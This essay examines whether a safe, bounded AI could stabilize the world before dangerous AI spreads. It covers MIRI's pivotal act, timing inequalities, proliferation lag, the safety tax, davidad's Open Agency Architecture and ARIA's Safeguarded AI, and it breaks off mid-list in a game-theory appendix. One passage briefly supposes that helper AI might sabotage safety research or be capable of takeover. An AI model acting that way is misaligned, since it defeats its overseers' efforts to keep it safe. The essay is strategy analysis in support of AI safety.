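# Whether a safe AI system for stabilizing the world could be ready before dangerous AI spreads

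## What it would mean for a safe system to arrive in time

Some AI safety researchers propose building a limited AI system, intended for protection and not for sale, to keep other people's AI from causing a catastrophe. It might secure computer networks, watch for dangerous projects or help governments enforce an agreement. Such a system is of little use if it comes late, because once dangerous AI is common, the protection has to hold against many users at once, some of them malicious. The proposal therefore depends on how soon the safe system could be ready and how soon dangerous ones could spread.

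The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2017), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, gave an early account of the idea by working backwards from a good long-run future. People would need a stable period, free of time pressure, to work out what such a future should be. First, somebody would have to end the *acute risk period*, when someone could build a catastrophically dangerous AI and nothing would reliably stop them. (The *Acute Risk Period* wiki entry on the forum LessWrong uses the term more broadly, counting every means of destroying civilization, including nuclear war.) The acute risk period would end through *stabilization*, which means using defence, monitoring or enforced agreement to bring the world to a state in which no one can cause a catastrophe with unsafe AI.

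MIRI expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities, to arrive before any other technology that could stabilize the world. It therefore imagined a single well-run project using AI for a small set of science and engineering tasks. In *AI for AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is skeptical of relying on one decisive act and thinks that many modest improvements by many people and systems could together achieve the same result. This difference affects the schedule because many modest improvements need many adopters.

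### Limited systems, guaranteed systems and helpers

A *bounded system* is an AI that its designers limit in goals, scope, time or ability to act. MIRI wanted the protective system to have only the capabilities it needs to end the acute risk period, because each further capability adds difficulty and new points of failure. In *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*, Bensinger wrote that developers should also over-engineer this system for safety, and that a good plan should fail safely even if the system turns out much smarter than they intended. He was correcting readers who thought MIRI was endorsing minimal safety work. For the time limit, David Dalrymple (davidad) suggested some decades in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*.

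*Guaranteed-safe AI* comes with a checkable argument that its effects stay within stated limits with a stated probability, which a bounded system need not have. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) builds this argument from three parts. The *world model* describes explicitly how the relevant part of the world behaves, including how it responds to the AI. The *specification* states precisely which outcomes are acceptable. The *verifier* produces evidence that others can audit, such as a proof that the AI meets the specification or an upper limit on the probability that it does not. *Formal verification* is verification by machine-checked mathematics. A *gatekeeper* is a safeguard that lets an AI act only when a checked proof covers the action.

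Dalrymple and colleagues argue for using a world model because tests alone carry hidden assumptions. If an autonomous car drives a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but only while other drivers behave as they did during the test. A guarantee, however, holds only relative to the model. If the model omits an effect that matters, people can still be harmed even though the proof is valid. The definition therefore requires the model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification, which is a great deal of work for any large part of the world.

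The hope is that AI will do much of the work of building the safe system. *Helper AI* means AI strong enough to do this, and *frontier AI* means the most capable general systems at a given date. Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot" in which frontier AI can greatly improve safety work but cannot yet disempower humanity, given the countermeasures in place. He is not sure that we will get one. Helper AI might already be strong enough to take over, or developers might move through the sweet spot very quickly. People might also fail to get good safety work out of the systems, because they cannot judge its quality or because the systems sabotage it. AI may also be able to speed up AI research well before it can speed up safety research.

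### Proliferation, lag and bought delay

*Proliferation* is the spread of a dangerous capability from the first developer to many actors. The *lag* is the time between the capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, offer a simple model of why a lag exists. An actor who invests *i* dollars in training computation gets a model of performance

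p = f_a(f_h(i)),

where f_h converts dollars into computation and f_a converts computation into performance. Both functions improve over time, as chips get cheaper and algorithms get better. The biggest spender therefore reaches any given level first, and others reach it later for less money. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. As an illustration, if the cost of some capability halved every year, an actor with an eighth of the leader's budget would be three years behind.

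The lag can also vanish if a developer releases a model's parameters (the learned numbers that make up the model), because others gain the capability at once and the developer cannot take it back. While the lag lasts, the leader can use its newer models for defence, though Pilz and colleagues warn that in fields such as biotechnology, attackers may keep the advantage even when defenders have better models.

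*Bought delay* is extra time that people gain through a pause, a treaty, a restriction or a leader's choice to slow down. The delay is rarely permanent. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that controls on computing power may affect when a capability becomes available, and to whom, more than whether it becomes available at all. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, reaches a similar result with an economic model. Export controls and limits on cloud access raise the price of a capability, which delays the actors for whom it was barely worth having, but the price keeps falling and more actors become interested.

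Estimates of how long dangerous AI could be delayed differ enormously, mostly because they assume different amounts of political will. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, allows ten years under strong international cooperation, one to three years if the US government secures the time, and two to nine months if the only time available is the leading company's head start. One ambitious proposal came from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, which called in July 2026 for delaying superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040, as Axios reported in *First look* (2026).

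### The timing condition

These quantities fit into one inequality. Let H be the date on which helper AI exists, B the time it then takes to build the safe system, and D the time it takes to deploy it. Let F be the date of the first dangerous system, L the lag and Δ the bought delay. The safe system arrives in time if

H + B + D ≤ F + L + Δ.

Deployment has its own term because a finished system protects no one until people use it, and AI does not speed up every step of deployment. Software repair is a small example. When AI discovers a vulnerability, developers must test each patch for conflicts, and administrators must then install it without taking their services down, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. So far, frontier AI has made finding flaws easier to a much greater extent than fixing them.

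In an example with invented numbers, helper AI arrives in 2027. The safe system then takes three years to build and two to deploy, so it is working in 2032. The first dangerous system appears in 2029, and the capability is widespread by 2030. Someone would therefore have to delay that spread by two years. In Greenblatt's terms, a leading company could not do that by using up its own lead, but the US government might be able to.

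On this account, a dangerous system is tolerable in the hands of one careful developer but not in those of a thousand careless owners. That is a fair description of misuse. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls the lag before dangerous AI spreads an "adaptation buffer", during which society knows what bad actors will soon be able to do and can prepare. But Toner excludes the risk that an AI system itself takes control, a risk humanity has no comparable experience of adapting to.

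For people who worry chiefly about that risk, the first dangerous system may already be fatal. Yudkowsky, in *AGI Ruin*, describes the basic challenge as getting a significant chance of there being any survivors at all. If that is right, the months before a second developer catches up are worth nothing, L drops out, and the condition becomes

H + B + D ≤ F + Δ.

The example now needs three years of delay instead of two. The delay must also come before the first dangerous system exists, because keeping that system out of other hands does not help if its own developer cannot control it. Many people hold views in between. They think the world might survive a first dangerous system but that each additional one adds to the risk, so for them the lag counts only in part.

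### Why it matters where the delay falls

H and F both depend on how fast frontier AI advances, so they tend to move together. Taking H over to the other side gives

B + D ≤ (F − H) + L + Δ.

The calendar years cancel out, leaving only the gap between the arrival of AI that can help and the arrival of AI that can do catastrophic harm, which is two years in the example. A general halt to frontier development before helper AI exists delays H and F equally, so it changes neither the gap nor Δ. A halt just after helper AI exists delays only F, provided that the builders may keep using the helpers they have. The table applies a two-year delay at different points in the invented example.

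| Two years of delay | Safe system works | First dangerous system | Dangerous AI widespread |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2032 | 2029 | 2030 |
| Halt before helper AI exists | 2034 | 2031 | 2032 |
| Halt just after helper AI exists | 2032 | 2031 | 2032 |
| Restricted access after the first dangerous system | 2032 | 2029 | 2032 |

The early halt still leaves the safe system two years late. With either a halt just after helper AI arrives or restricted access, the safe system is ready in time. Under the strict condition, however, it is one year late with the later halt and three years late with restricted access.

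An early halt can still gain time. If people spent those two years writing part of the world model by hand, and that cut the build time by a year, the halt would have gained one year out of two. Much of the disagreement over when to pause is about who would do the building, because an early halt gains more if humans must do it. Carlsmith attributes to MIRI's leaders, as of early 2024, the view that alignment (making an AI's aims reliably match what people intend) has to wait for humans with enhanced intelligence, with a long global pause in the meantime. On that view, the start of building does not depend on frontier AI, so the full length of a halt counts as time gained, whenever it begins before the first dangerous system.

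Carlsmith leans towards using limited restraint inside the sweet spot, where AI can put the time to use. Bostrom (2026) reaches a related conclusion in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He asks which launch date would give people now alive the most and best years of life. He assumes that safety work goes fastest once researchers can study the real system, with very fast progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about a year, and slower progress after that. For many settings of his model, the best policy is to reach AGI quickly and pause briefly before deploying it. This result depends heavily on the assumed rates, which nobody has measured, and his pause comes at full AGI, possibly well after the first useful AI helpers.

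There are reasons to distrust a plan that delays all restraint until the end. Carlsmith concedes that earlier restraint could make later restraint easier, since governments and companies would have practised it, and that people who race ahead while promising to stop later are hard to believe. Bostrom worries that a pause that comes too early would look pointless and make the public less willing to accept another. He also notes that chips and algorithms may keep improving during a pause, so that AI jumps ahead when it ends. In that case, a two-year pause would yield less than two years of Δ. A leader who slows down alone has even less time, because the pause ends when a competitor catches up, and Bostrom puts current leads at a few months.

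### The safety tax

The *safety tax* is the extra cost, time or lost performance of building a system the safe way. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* treats it as a problem of competition in which developers split their spending between safety, which determines the chance of disaster, and performance, which determines how they fare against rivals. A developer who builds the safe way while others do not falls behind. In the timing condition, the tax is mainly the extra time needed to build the safe system.

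In *Safety tax functions*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) measures the safety tax as the ratio of investment in safety to investment in capability, so a 10% tax means ten cents on safety for every dollar on capability. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a team of fixed size could build a version of its protective system without safeguards in eighteen months. At a 10% tax, the work would take about twenty months. At 100%, it would take three years, the build time in the example above. More staff would speed up tasks that can be done in parallel, but some problems take time to think through.

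The safety tax, or the ratio of safety spending to capability spending, can change a good deal as a technology grows more powerful. Some safety problems, such as correcting errors in noisy signals, can be solved once and the solution applied cheaply from then on. Others, such as computer security, need continuing work because new infrastructure keeps opening new routes of attack. Cotton-Barratt thinks that most technologies mix the two. A weak technology needs little safety work and a mature one needs a steady amount, but between these stages there is usually a peak, when people must pay for new research as well as the safeguards themselves. The height of that peak probably matters most for whether developers can agree to pay. A tax that never exceeds 0.1% should be fairly easy to accept, while one that reaches a thousand times capability spending would take very serious coordination. It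 also matters how suddenly the peak arrives, how long it lasts and where the tax settles in the long run. Permitting only a lower chance of disaster increases the safety work needed at every level of capability.

For AI, Cotton-Barratt expects the peak when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. This favours a bounded system, provided that something below that level can end the acute risk period, because its builders would never reach the peak. Starting early can only help so much, because some safety work may only become possible once AI has reached a certain capability. That work would have to be done during the build time that begins at H, however much money is spent beforehand.

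## Up to 2023: a limited AI to end the danger, and the first dated plan for one

Before anyone wrote a schedule for a protective AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI thought the first careful developers should use their AI to carry out a *pivotal act*, an intervention large enough to stop everybody else from building an AI that destroys the world. The article *Pivotal act* on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment, limits the term to actions that will still make a large positive difference in a billion years. Curing cancer or making a billion dollars on the stock market would not qualify, because other developers would carry on as before and one of them would eventually build something lethal.

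In several of the article's examples, a limited AI has one large job. It could prevent hostile superintelligences from arising, perhaps only temporarily, or help scan human brains and run them as software. In one case, the developers run fifty researchers this way at ten thousand times normal speed. Each researcher would experience 2,500 years in three calendar months, enough time to study alignment without hurrying, though this would not stop any rivals.

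The AI for such a job would be a *task-directed AGI*, which follows orders of limited scope instead of pursuing long-term goals of its own. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* gives reasons why such a system might be easier to make safe. Developers can limit its power to what the task requires, and it can ask them questions while it works. Describing a safe way to do one task is also probably simpler than describing everything people value. Asking questions takes time, though, and in the discussion under the article, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected that a system which needs a person for every medium- or long-term decision would rapidly become impractical. He preferred one that mostly predicts what its users would say. Yudkowsky thought it was plausibly a lot easier to get an AI to do a job with few side effects than to get such predictions right.

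*Minimality principle*, an entry in LessWrong's wiki, adds a deadline by proposing that the first AGI should carry out the least dangerous plan that keeps the next ones from destroying the world six months later. "Least dangerous" refers to the kind of thinking the AI has to do, so a plan that looks alarming from outside may still qualify.

### How long the leader would have

Six months is one estimate of the lag, and Yudkowsky gave several others. In an online debate about alignment with the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo in September 2021, he spoke of a period of three months to two years, at best, in which only a very few actors would have AGI. In a chat with invited guests that month, published as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, he said DeepMind would develop AGI first and somebody else would follow about a year later. If the second developer was Anthropic,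 it might hold back too. After two years the technology would start to reach Facebook's AI lab, hobbyists at home and intelligence agencies that steal code from each other, and he could not see how the world would survive beyond that point.

In *AGI Ruin* (June 2022), he expected five more actors to be able to destroy the world two years after the leader could. Elsewhere in the essay, he has the next dangerous project arriving six months to three years later. He does not derive any of these figures, so they are best read as one person's guesses. He also thought that restraint could only postpone the deadline. If every powerful actor held back, weaker ones would still catch up eventually, unless computer hardware and software both stopped improving everywhere.

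How much of the lead would safety work use up? Yudkowsky had put a number on this in February 2017, in Arbital's *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*. He compares two projects with the same ideas and similar computing power. One cuts every corner, while the other hurries where it can but keeps its chance of success above 25%. He expects the careful project to take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less. If the careless project takes T years, the careful one therefore takes at least

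T + min(T/2, 2) years.

A careful team facing a careless rival who needs one year must start with a lead of at least six months. If the rival needs four years or more, the lead must be at least two years. In 2021, Yudkowsky allowed for a lead of at most two years, which would only just meet that second requirement.

His reasons come largely from ordinary engineering. NASA has written almost bug-free code for some projects, at a hundred times the cost per line. A cautious AI team could not rent computers from Amazon, because it would not trust Amazon with the code. If a person must approve the system's major actions, the system can go no faster than that person.

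Nate Soares, also of MIRI, went into more detail in *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*, a list he wrote in July 2017. He imagines a team that could have its AI recursively improving itself within a year if it were reckless. In one example, the team wants alarms that go off when the system thinks about forbidden subjects, but nobody can read its thoughts well enough to set them. In another, the parts of the system depend on each other in so many hidden ways that the programmers need many months to separate them by hand. Soares warned readers not to treat the list as representative, and said that the real trouble would start earlier, with a system whose workings nobody understood. According to notes published with the list, a careful group needs a lead of more than a year, including the advantage it gets from ideas it has kept to itself. In 2017 MIRI also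 expected that if a group left safety until the end, most kinds of AGI could not be aligned without delays of several years.

This is why Yudkowsky cared so much about secrecy. In the 2021 chat he described the time remaining before AGI as a common resource that researchers use up for status and salaries, because each published method or model helps everyone else catch up. He argued that a developer that stops publishing only in the last months has already given away nearly everything, so the next group needs only about three months more. He had little hope of gaining time in other ways. He thought a campaign of public fear might delay AGI by three months or two years, but asked what use the delay would be if nobody knew how to align the AI at the end of it.

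On the timing condition, he thought that building the safe system would take longer than the lag, and that nobody could add much delay. He also saw no shortcut through weaker AI, arguing in *AGI Ruin* that no AI can be both too weak to be dangerous and strong enough to stop every other project. His example is a sponge, which is safe, but building one does not prevent Facebook from destroying the world six months later.

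### Whether the plan shortens its own lead

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, thought that planning a pivotal act would itself reduce the time available. *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) argues that a company which means to shut down its competitors by force will frighten them into racing harder and taking more risks. Critch also thought that advocates overlooked what could happen before AGI. He argued that a leading company will probably develop other surprising capabilities first, and can show them to influential outsiders, who can then help bring in regulation well before AGI arrives. A sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, proposes that many states and companies each put part of a protective system in place, a piece at a time.

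In the comments on *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, pointed out that governments had not banned gain-of-function research, in which biologists make pathogens more dangerous, despite frightening demonstrations and plenty of regulatory ideas. Another commenter doubted that one more motive would much affect a race that developers already had many reasons to run. A third argued that a team able to stop all its rivals should assume that they are close behind. About a year later, Wentworth conceded that governments had moved marginally closer to stopping AI capabilities research, though there was still no ban and he did not expect one.

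The disagreement matters for the schedule because it concerns when a delay to dangerous AI could begin. Critch hoped to secure some delay before AGI existed, whereas a pivotal act has to happen between the arrival of the first AGI and the spread of dangerous AI. Critch's view gained a little support in 2023, when MIRI made policy its top objective because the release of ChatGPT had made meaningful regulation seem more likely.

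### The Open Agency Architecture

None of these ideas had a timeline. The *Open Agency Architecture*, which davidad published in December 2022, was soon given one. In April 2023, Kolly and Segerie's *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* explained the architecture to a wider audience and included a roadmap. Much of its appendix is davidad's own text.

He meant the system as a stopgap. He would have preferred AI that people could trust as a virtuous moral agent, but feared that nobody would manage this before somebody built AGI. He therefore looked for a defensive system that required less understanding of human values. It is called an agency because it resembles an organisation, with many people and AI services doing separate jobs. The system keeps learning about the world, planning and acting separate so people can inspect what passes between them.

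The work starts with the world model. AI systems close to general intelligence, called modellers, turn scientific knowledge into formal descriptions, from quantum chemistry upwards. Kolly and Segerie mention reviewing two million papers. The level of detail varies with the situation. If a robot is doing a chemistry experiment, the model must include enough chemistry to rule out an explosion, but in an ordinary room it can usually ignore the molecules. Humans check the model line by line. Scientific theories conflict, and some uncertainties are hard to express as a single probability, so the result is a large set of models. Infra-Bayesianism is the mathematics for handling such sets.

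People produce the specification with help from AI services called elicitors. Most of its conditions are prohibitions, such as not raising anyone's chance of dying, and a few describe the large protective job that the system is supposed to do. davidad hoped to write many of the prohibitions as boundaries that the AI must not cross, for example around a human body. Such a rule covers violence and pandemics but not cancer, which develops inside the boundary. Some elicitors search for futures that meet every written condition but would still appal people, who can then add the conditions they forgot.

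Next, an AI learns how to do that job by trial and error inside the world model, much as DeepMind's program MuZero learned Go by planning with a model of the game. It learns a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions based on what has happened so far. During training, a simulator exposes the policy to unfavourable cases that the set of models allows.

A *model checker*, a program that works through a system's possible behaviours, then tries to prove that the policy is acceptable. Write 𝓜 for the set of models and ε for the chance of failure that people are prepared to accept. In simplified form, the proof must show that

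P_M(the policy meets the specification) ≥ 1 − ε for every model M in 𝓜.

The checker rejects the policy if it fails too often in even one plausible model. Other AI systems suggest where the checker should look first. Bad suggestions slow the check but cannot make its answer wrong, so people don't need to trust those systems.

Several policies may pass, so a bargaining program calculates how each group of stakeholders would fare under each one and selects a compromise that could not be improved for one group without harming another. The stakeholders then read reports on the chosen policy and on where the world is heading without it, and decide together whether to deploy it.

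Once deployed, the policy works at a high level and trains narrow agents for small tasks, such as writing a program or moving a robot arm. Every agent has a time limit, after which its reward turns negative, so it learns to wind down. The operators therefore have a shutdown timer but no shutdown button. In Kolly and Segerie's example, a narrow agent might run for a minute and the top-level policy for a week, after which people can start again if they dislike the outcome. davidad had first allowed decades. The shorter limit is important because he was optimistic about finding conditions that keep people safe for a few weeks, until someone finds a better solution. Kolly and Segerie warn that relying on a partial solution for decades could be risky.

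### Four hypotheses and one claim about speed

davidad thought the plan would work if four hypotheses were true:

- *Scientific sufficiency*: it is feasible to train a world model that is accurate enough to end the acute risk period and that a group of humans fully understands, in the way that people understand existing science.
- *Deontic sufficiency*: there are features of possible futures, understandable to humans, such that keeping all of them within bounds makes it very likely that humanity survives. It must also be feasible to keep them there with technology that science can reach.
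- *Model-checking feasibility*: it could become feasible to train policies whose performance a checker can bound with high confidence, and soon enough that a coalition able to carry out the plan would gain by switching to it.
- *Time-bounded optimization*: developers can set time limits on AI trained by trial and error so that it performs well without fixing the world's future permanently.

Only model-checking feasibility includes an explicit claim about speed. Its "soon enough" has no date and depends on what the members of the coalition could do instead. A company that expects to win the race next year has little reason to wait five years for a method of proof. Scientific sufficiency has no deadline, but it affects the schedule because humans have to understand the finished model, and AI does not speed up their reading. Deontic sufficiency is about whether suitable conditions exist. The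 time limits in the last hypothesis apply to a system that already exists.

There was some evidence that checking could improve quickly. According to Kolly and Segerie, the best methods could verify a network of a hundred neurons in 2017 and one of a million in 2022. But the methods could handle only simple cases of policies that act in an environment, and Kolly and Segerie were unsure whether this would change within a few years. AI has since become much better at finding proofs, but somebody still has to supply the world model that the proofs are about.

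### The 2023 roadmap

The roadmap describes the case in which everything happens as fast as possible, with later limits for the last two stages.

| Stage | Planned date | Publicly known result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Research projects and small prototypes | Third quarter of 2023 | Mathematical groundwork, but no working toy version by about the start of 2025 |
| Projects inside AI companies | Fourth quarter of 2023 | None |
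| Formal commitments from the labs | Late 2024 or 2025, and no later than 2028 | A joint position paper in 2024, but no commitments |
| International consortium to build the system | Planning from 2024, credibly in place by 2029 | None |

The research projects were small enough for interns. They would train language models to write formal models in PRISM, an existing modelling language, and to guide a model checker. They would also build a toy "infra-Bayesian Super Mario" and then apply the same methods to electricity grids. A later reviewer, who had discussed the plan with davidad in person, wrote in the comments on Kolly and Segerie that most of the technical work had gone into mathematical fundamentals, for example through funding for logicians and category theorists. Nobody had published the Super Mario prototype by about the start of 2025. One reader who had studied infra-Bayesianism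 with Vanessa Kosoy, one of its creators, said that neither of them could guess what such a game would be.

For the industry stage, davidad took a different route and became a programme director at ARIA, a British government research agency. In March 2024 he noted that his ARIA programme thesis had made the original post largely outdated. He stopped using "Open Agency Architecture" as a proper name, although he still regarded the new programme as an open agency architecture.

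In the roadmap, "the critical thing" was a collective commitment from the labs to invest more in the architecture. To get it, davidad wanted introductions to their chief executives, a very clear request and a public position paper signed by famous researchers. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, published in May 2024 and co-written by Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others, is close to that paper, although it argues for a broader family of methods. No lab is known to have followed it with the kind of commitment he wanted. The fast date has now passed, and about two years remain before the late one.

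The 2029 date for the consortium has a political rationale. davidad thought a credible consortium had to exist by then if the plan was not to feel like a slowdown to people who favour rapid progress. This presumably assumes that those people would not have AGI much earlier, which was uncertain even at the time. One commenter on his original post would have been surprised if AI did not surpass humans within five years, or by about the end of 2027. On that forecast, the labs could have made their commitments by the 2028 limit and still been too late.

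The roadmap also gives no date for a finished world model, the first proofs or deployment. For the timing condition, it gives roughly when serious building might begin, but no estimate of the build time B or the deployment time D.

### Whether the plan could be quick enough

Kolly and Segerie admired the plan but also called it crazy. They thought the major labs would have to stop developing larger and larger models for at least a year, or longer if the simulation needed a lot of computing power. They also thought the approach was so expensive that its builders would need AI very close to AGI. The plan could fail quickly if AGI arrived early or if one major lab refused to stop.

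The halt is hard to avoid because the plan needs such advanced helpers. Kolly and Segerie guess that the modellers would have to be more capable than an AI that can publish papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They treat the NeurIPS level as the threshold at which AI can begin to improve itself, so a dangerous system might already exist by the time the helpers do. The gap F − H would then be about zero or negative, and B + D would have to fit within the lag and the bought delay. If the first dangerous system is already fatal, the lag does not count, and the halt would have to last as long as the entire project.

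A year seems short for that. davidad agreed that the world model would be one of humanity's most significant science projects, but expected it to cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. A project's cost is a poor guide to how long it will take, and the collider, which CERN's council approved in 1994, first ran in 2008. AI modellers could write equations much faster than engineers can install magnets, but one reader of the explainer still guessed that the simulation would take closer to sixty years than six.

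Human checking could be the slowest part. Kosoy estimated that only three people in the world fully understood her writings on infra-Bayesianism. The project would need experts from many sciences to review work written in that form. davidad pointed to Google's codebase, which has several billion lines, each reviewed by at least three people. This shows that human review is possible on a very large scale, but Google did not have to finish within a year.

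Kolly and Segerie thought that OpenAI's plan at the time, to have AI do alignment research, might be more realistic. An AI that helps with alignment research seemed much easier to build than one that can formalize the world, so H would come earlier. They added that such an AI might end up proposing davidad's plan itself. Jacob Cannell, who had suggested training AI in simulated worlds without formal proofs, said that his approach assumed less time than davidad's, but he still worried that there was not enough time for it.

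The reviewer who had talked with davidad doubted that the simulation could be good enough without using too much computing power, and found it very implausible that the simulation would be as easy to build as the collider. The reviewer also doubted that checkers could prove the relevant properties, and gave a robot factory as a test case. Useful AI should at least be able to build and run one, but proving it safe by these methods seemed infeasible. Even if all of this worked, the reviewer did not expect governments and companies to accept the safety tax.

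The reviewer and davidad also disagreed about how much existing AI could do. The reviewer was very skeptical that AI systems created before mid-2024 could run a Tesla factory without people for a year at more than a tenth of normal productivity, while davidad was more hopeful. The reviewer was unsure how much this mattered to the overall plan, but it affects the starting date. If people can get far more out of existing systems than they have so far, building can begin with weaker helpers, and F − H becomes larger.

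### The replies

Kolly and Segerie reply that the model would not need a unified theory of physics, because a policy that passes the check will be very cautious. The checker would reject a policy that risked interfering with experiments at CERN, for example. Leaving out that physics makes the model smaller and the work quicker. But a policy that avoids everything the model does not cover may also avoid the large task people wanted it for, and so share the weakness of Yudkowsky's sponge. The robot factory is a fair test for this reason. The plan has to find a task big enough to end the acute risk period and simple enough to model, and neither davidad's post nor the explainer works through an example in detail.

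Kolly and Segerie also cite precedents such as Google Maps and the Airbus models that have never had a severe accident. They accept that the plan was impossible in 2023 but hope it will become possible with AI in Carlsmith's sweet spot, almost general but not yet too dangerous.

On political will, davidad thought that decision-makers would find it easier to join a coalition if they knew in advance how it would share the benefits, which the bargaining step is meant to settle. He compared the project to the International Space Station rather than the Manhattan Project because different labs would be good at different parts of the work. He acknowledged that the argument depends on leaders believing that the race carries a real chance of catastrophe even for the winner. He was more optimistic than some that many of them already believed this.

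His broadest reply was that the plan would fail safely, because he expected people to discover before deployment if any of the four hypotheses was false. This is convincing for the proofs, since a policy without a proof would not be deployed. It is less convincing for the world model, since a valid proof would not reveal what the model leaves out.

A failure would also waste time. If the labs halted for a year and then learned that no checker could handle the policy, they would have used up the delay. A failure does little harm only if it comes early, while people can still switch to another plan. The reviewer wanted small prototypes for this reason and expected them to fail. A commenter on the original post had made a similar request, arguing that if the mathematics worked at all, a toy example should show it. davidad agreed and said such a demonstration was on his list.

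About two years after the explainer appeared, one of its two authors said the lack of prototypes was the main reason not to recommend such approaches to policymakers. The author still thought this was the only plan that could let a very powerful AI end the acute risk period, but that it would probably not be ready in time.

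## 2024: the argument that under fifteen years would be soon enough

The 2023 roadmap gave no date for a finished protective system, so nobody could say whether it would be late. In *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis for his programme at ARIA, Dalrymple (2024), the davidad of the Open Agency Architecture, asked instead how long rival developers would be willing to wait. His answer was just under fifteen years, provided that safely built AI earned more than 5% of what unconstrained AI would have earned in the meantime. This is an estimate of Δ, the bought delay in the timing condition, which the rivals would pay for out of their own future income.

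According to ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024), the agency planned to spend £59 million over four years, ending in about 2028. By then, Dalrymple wanted the programme to produce one convincing demonstration in a narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid or running a supply chain, which is much less than a system to protect the world. The AI would have to outperform existing methods and be more robust, in an application worth billions of pounds if everyone adopted it. He hoped this would persuade scientists, and then companies and governments, that the longer route was worth taking.

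### How the gatekeeper works

Developers usually test a frontier model by asking it a fixed set of questions or having skilled people try to provoke bad behaviour. Dalrymple objected that both methods cover only what the testers think of, while users will try other prompts and build the model into larger programs. As in the Open Agency Architecture, he wanted a proof that the chance of an unsafe outcome stays below a chosen limit. The proof would have to hold for an infinite family of plausible starting conditions, which no finite number of tests could cover.

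The jobs are much the same as in that architecture, but copies of a single frontier model do most of them, each trained further for its job. Some copies draft the specification and the world model for humans to review. Another copy learns the task itself, through training that favours easily verified networks. An AI-driven search then looks for a proof that this copy meets the specification. The operators deploy the system only after a simple, formally verified program accepts the proof.

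One of the thesis's examples of a specification concerns harm that the AI itself causes. In words, it requires that

P(someone comes to harm who would have been unharmed had the AI done nothing) < 1/10,000.

Dalrymple would let the acting system be strongly superhuman, because nobody has to trust the AI that finds the proof. He would keep the copies that draft the specification and the world model at roughly human level.

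In a revision later in 2024, Dalrymple conceded that AI might not be able to find all the proofs the plan needed, and he began to also explore weaker certificates based on randomised calculations. Some of these are sure to give the right answer only as computing time grows without limit, so he wanted them combined with a search for the worst cases. Using weaker certificates could shorten the build time, but an estimate of this kind may still be wrong when people rely on it. The revision also describes software that compares incoming data with the world model after deployment, and a cautious backup controller that takes over when the software can no longer verify the main controller.

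Compared with the Open Agency Architecture, the first steps are much smaller. A grid operator needs a model of the grid, including power stations, demand and weather, but not of most of the rest of the world.

### What the programme had to demonstrate

Dalrymple divided the work into three technical areas, each aimed at a common reason for dismissing the idea.

*Scaffolding* was for people who think nobody can formally define what it means to be safe in the real world. The teams would build a modelling language, a proof checker and tools that an engineer or epidemiologist could use without being a mathematician. Models from different fields had to fit together, because a lockdown, for example, changes the demand for electricity. The language was supposed to generalise many existing ones, from differential equations to Bayesian networks, and much of the early work was pure theory.

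*Machine learning* was aimed at people who accept that safety can be specified but expect a verified system to be too expensive or too weak to compete. Its goal was to train a controller for a complex system, in simulation, with proven limits on its risk and better performance than uncertified rivals. *Applications* had to show that somebody would use the result, and its goal was for an organisation to run such a system in production.

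Dalrymple looked for applications that scientists already understood well and that were not chaotic, where the main difficulty was the number of components. After feedback on the first version of the thesis, he brought the early applications work forward so that the needs of real users could shape the tools. This was sensible, though work on well-understood problems reveals little about how long poorly understood ones would take.

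He also planned different levels of secrecy for the three areas. The scaffolding would be open to everyone, since he hoped countries would use it to check certificates from each other's AI systems. The machine-learning work would take place inside a single British institution with strict security. If it succeeded, it would produce a method for making AI reliably follow any specification, including a malicious one, and Dalrymple did not want that method to spread. ARIA set aside £18 million for the machine-learning work but later moved the money into tooling. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis v2* explains that the agency did this because frontier AI had advanced faster than it expected.

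A well-run grid would still be far from a world in which nobody can cause a catastrophe with AI. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* and now leads the ARIA programme, tried to explain how to bridge this gap in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She argued that many narrow applications could add up to broad protection. Verified software could remove the vulnerabilities that attackers use. AI could also help build a defence against engineered diseases, which would involve screening DNA orders for fragments that help a virus enter human cells and preparing antibodies in advance. She acknowledged that the biological part is beyond current abilities. A successful grid demonstration would therefore provide some evidence about whether the method works, but much less about how many years the whole defence would take.

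### Two developers and a choice

Even a working method would not protect anyone if developers ignored it. Dalrymple's "aspirational theory of change" was that a scientific consensus could make it rational for rivals to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees until the acute risk period was over. Scientists would have to agree that the method was feasible, could eventually defend humanity against rogue AI, would take less than fifteen years to do so, and would yield more than 5% of unconstrained AI's value in the meantime. *Davidad's Provably Safe AI Architecture*, a forum post from February 2024, described this shift in incentives as a key motivation for the project.

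Appendix B of the thesis supports the argument with a game between two developers. Each chooses either the safe design or mainstream AI, which here means racing ahead without guarantees. Winning the race with a mainstream AI that behaves well is worth 1, and an accident is worth 0 to both players. The other assumptions are:

- Mainstream AI causes an accident with probability 50%, and the safe design with probability 0.6%.
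- If both players make the same choice, each wins half the time. A player who builds safely against a racer wins only 5% of the time.
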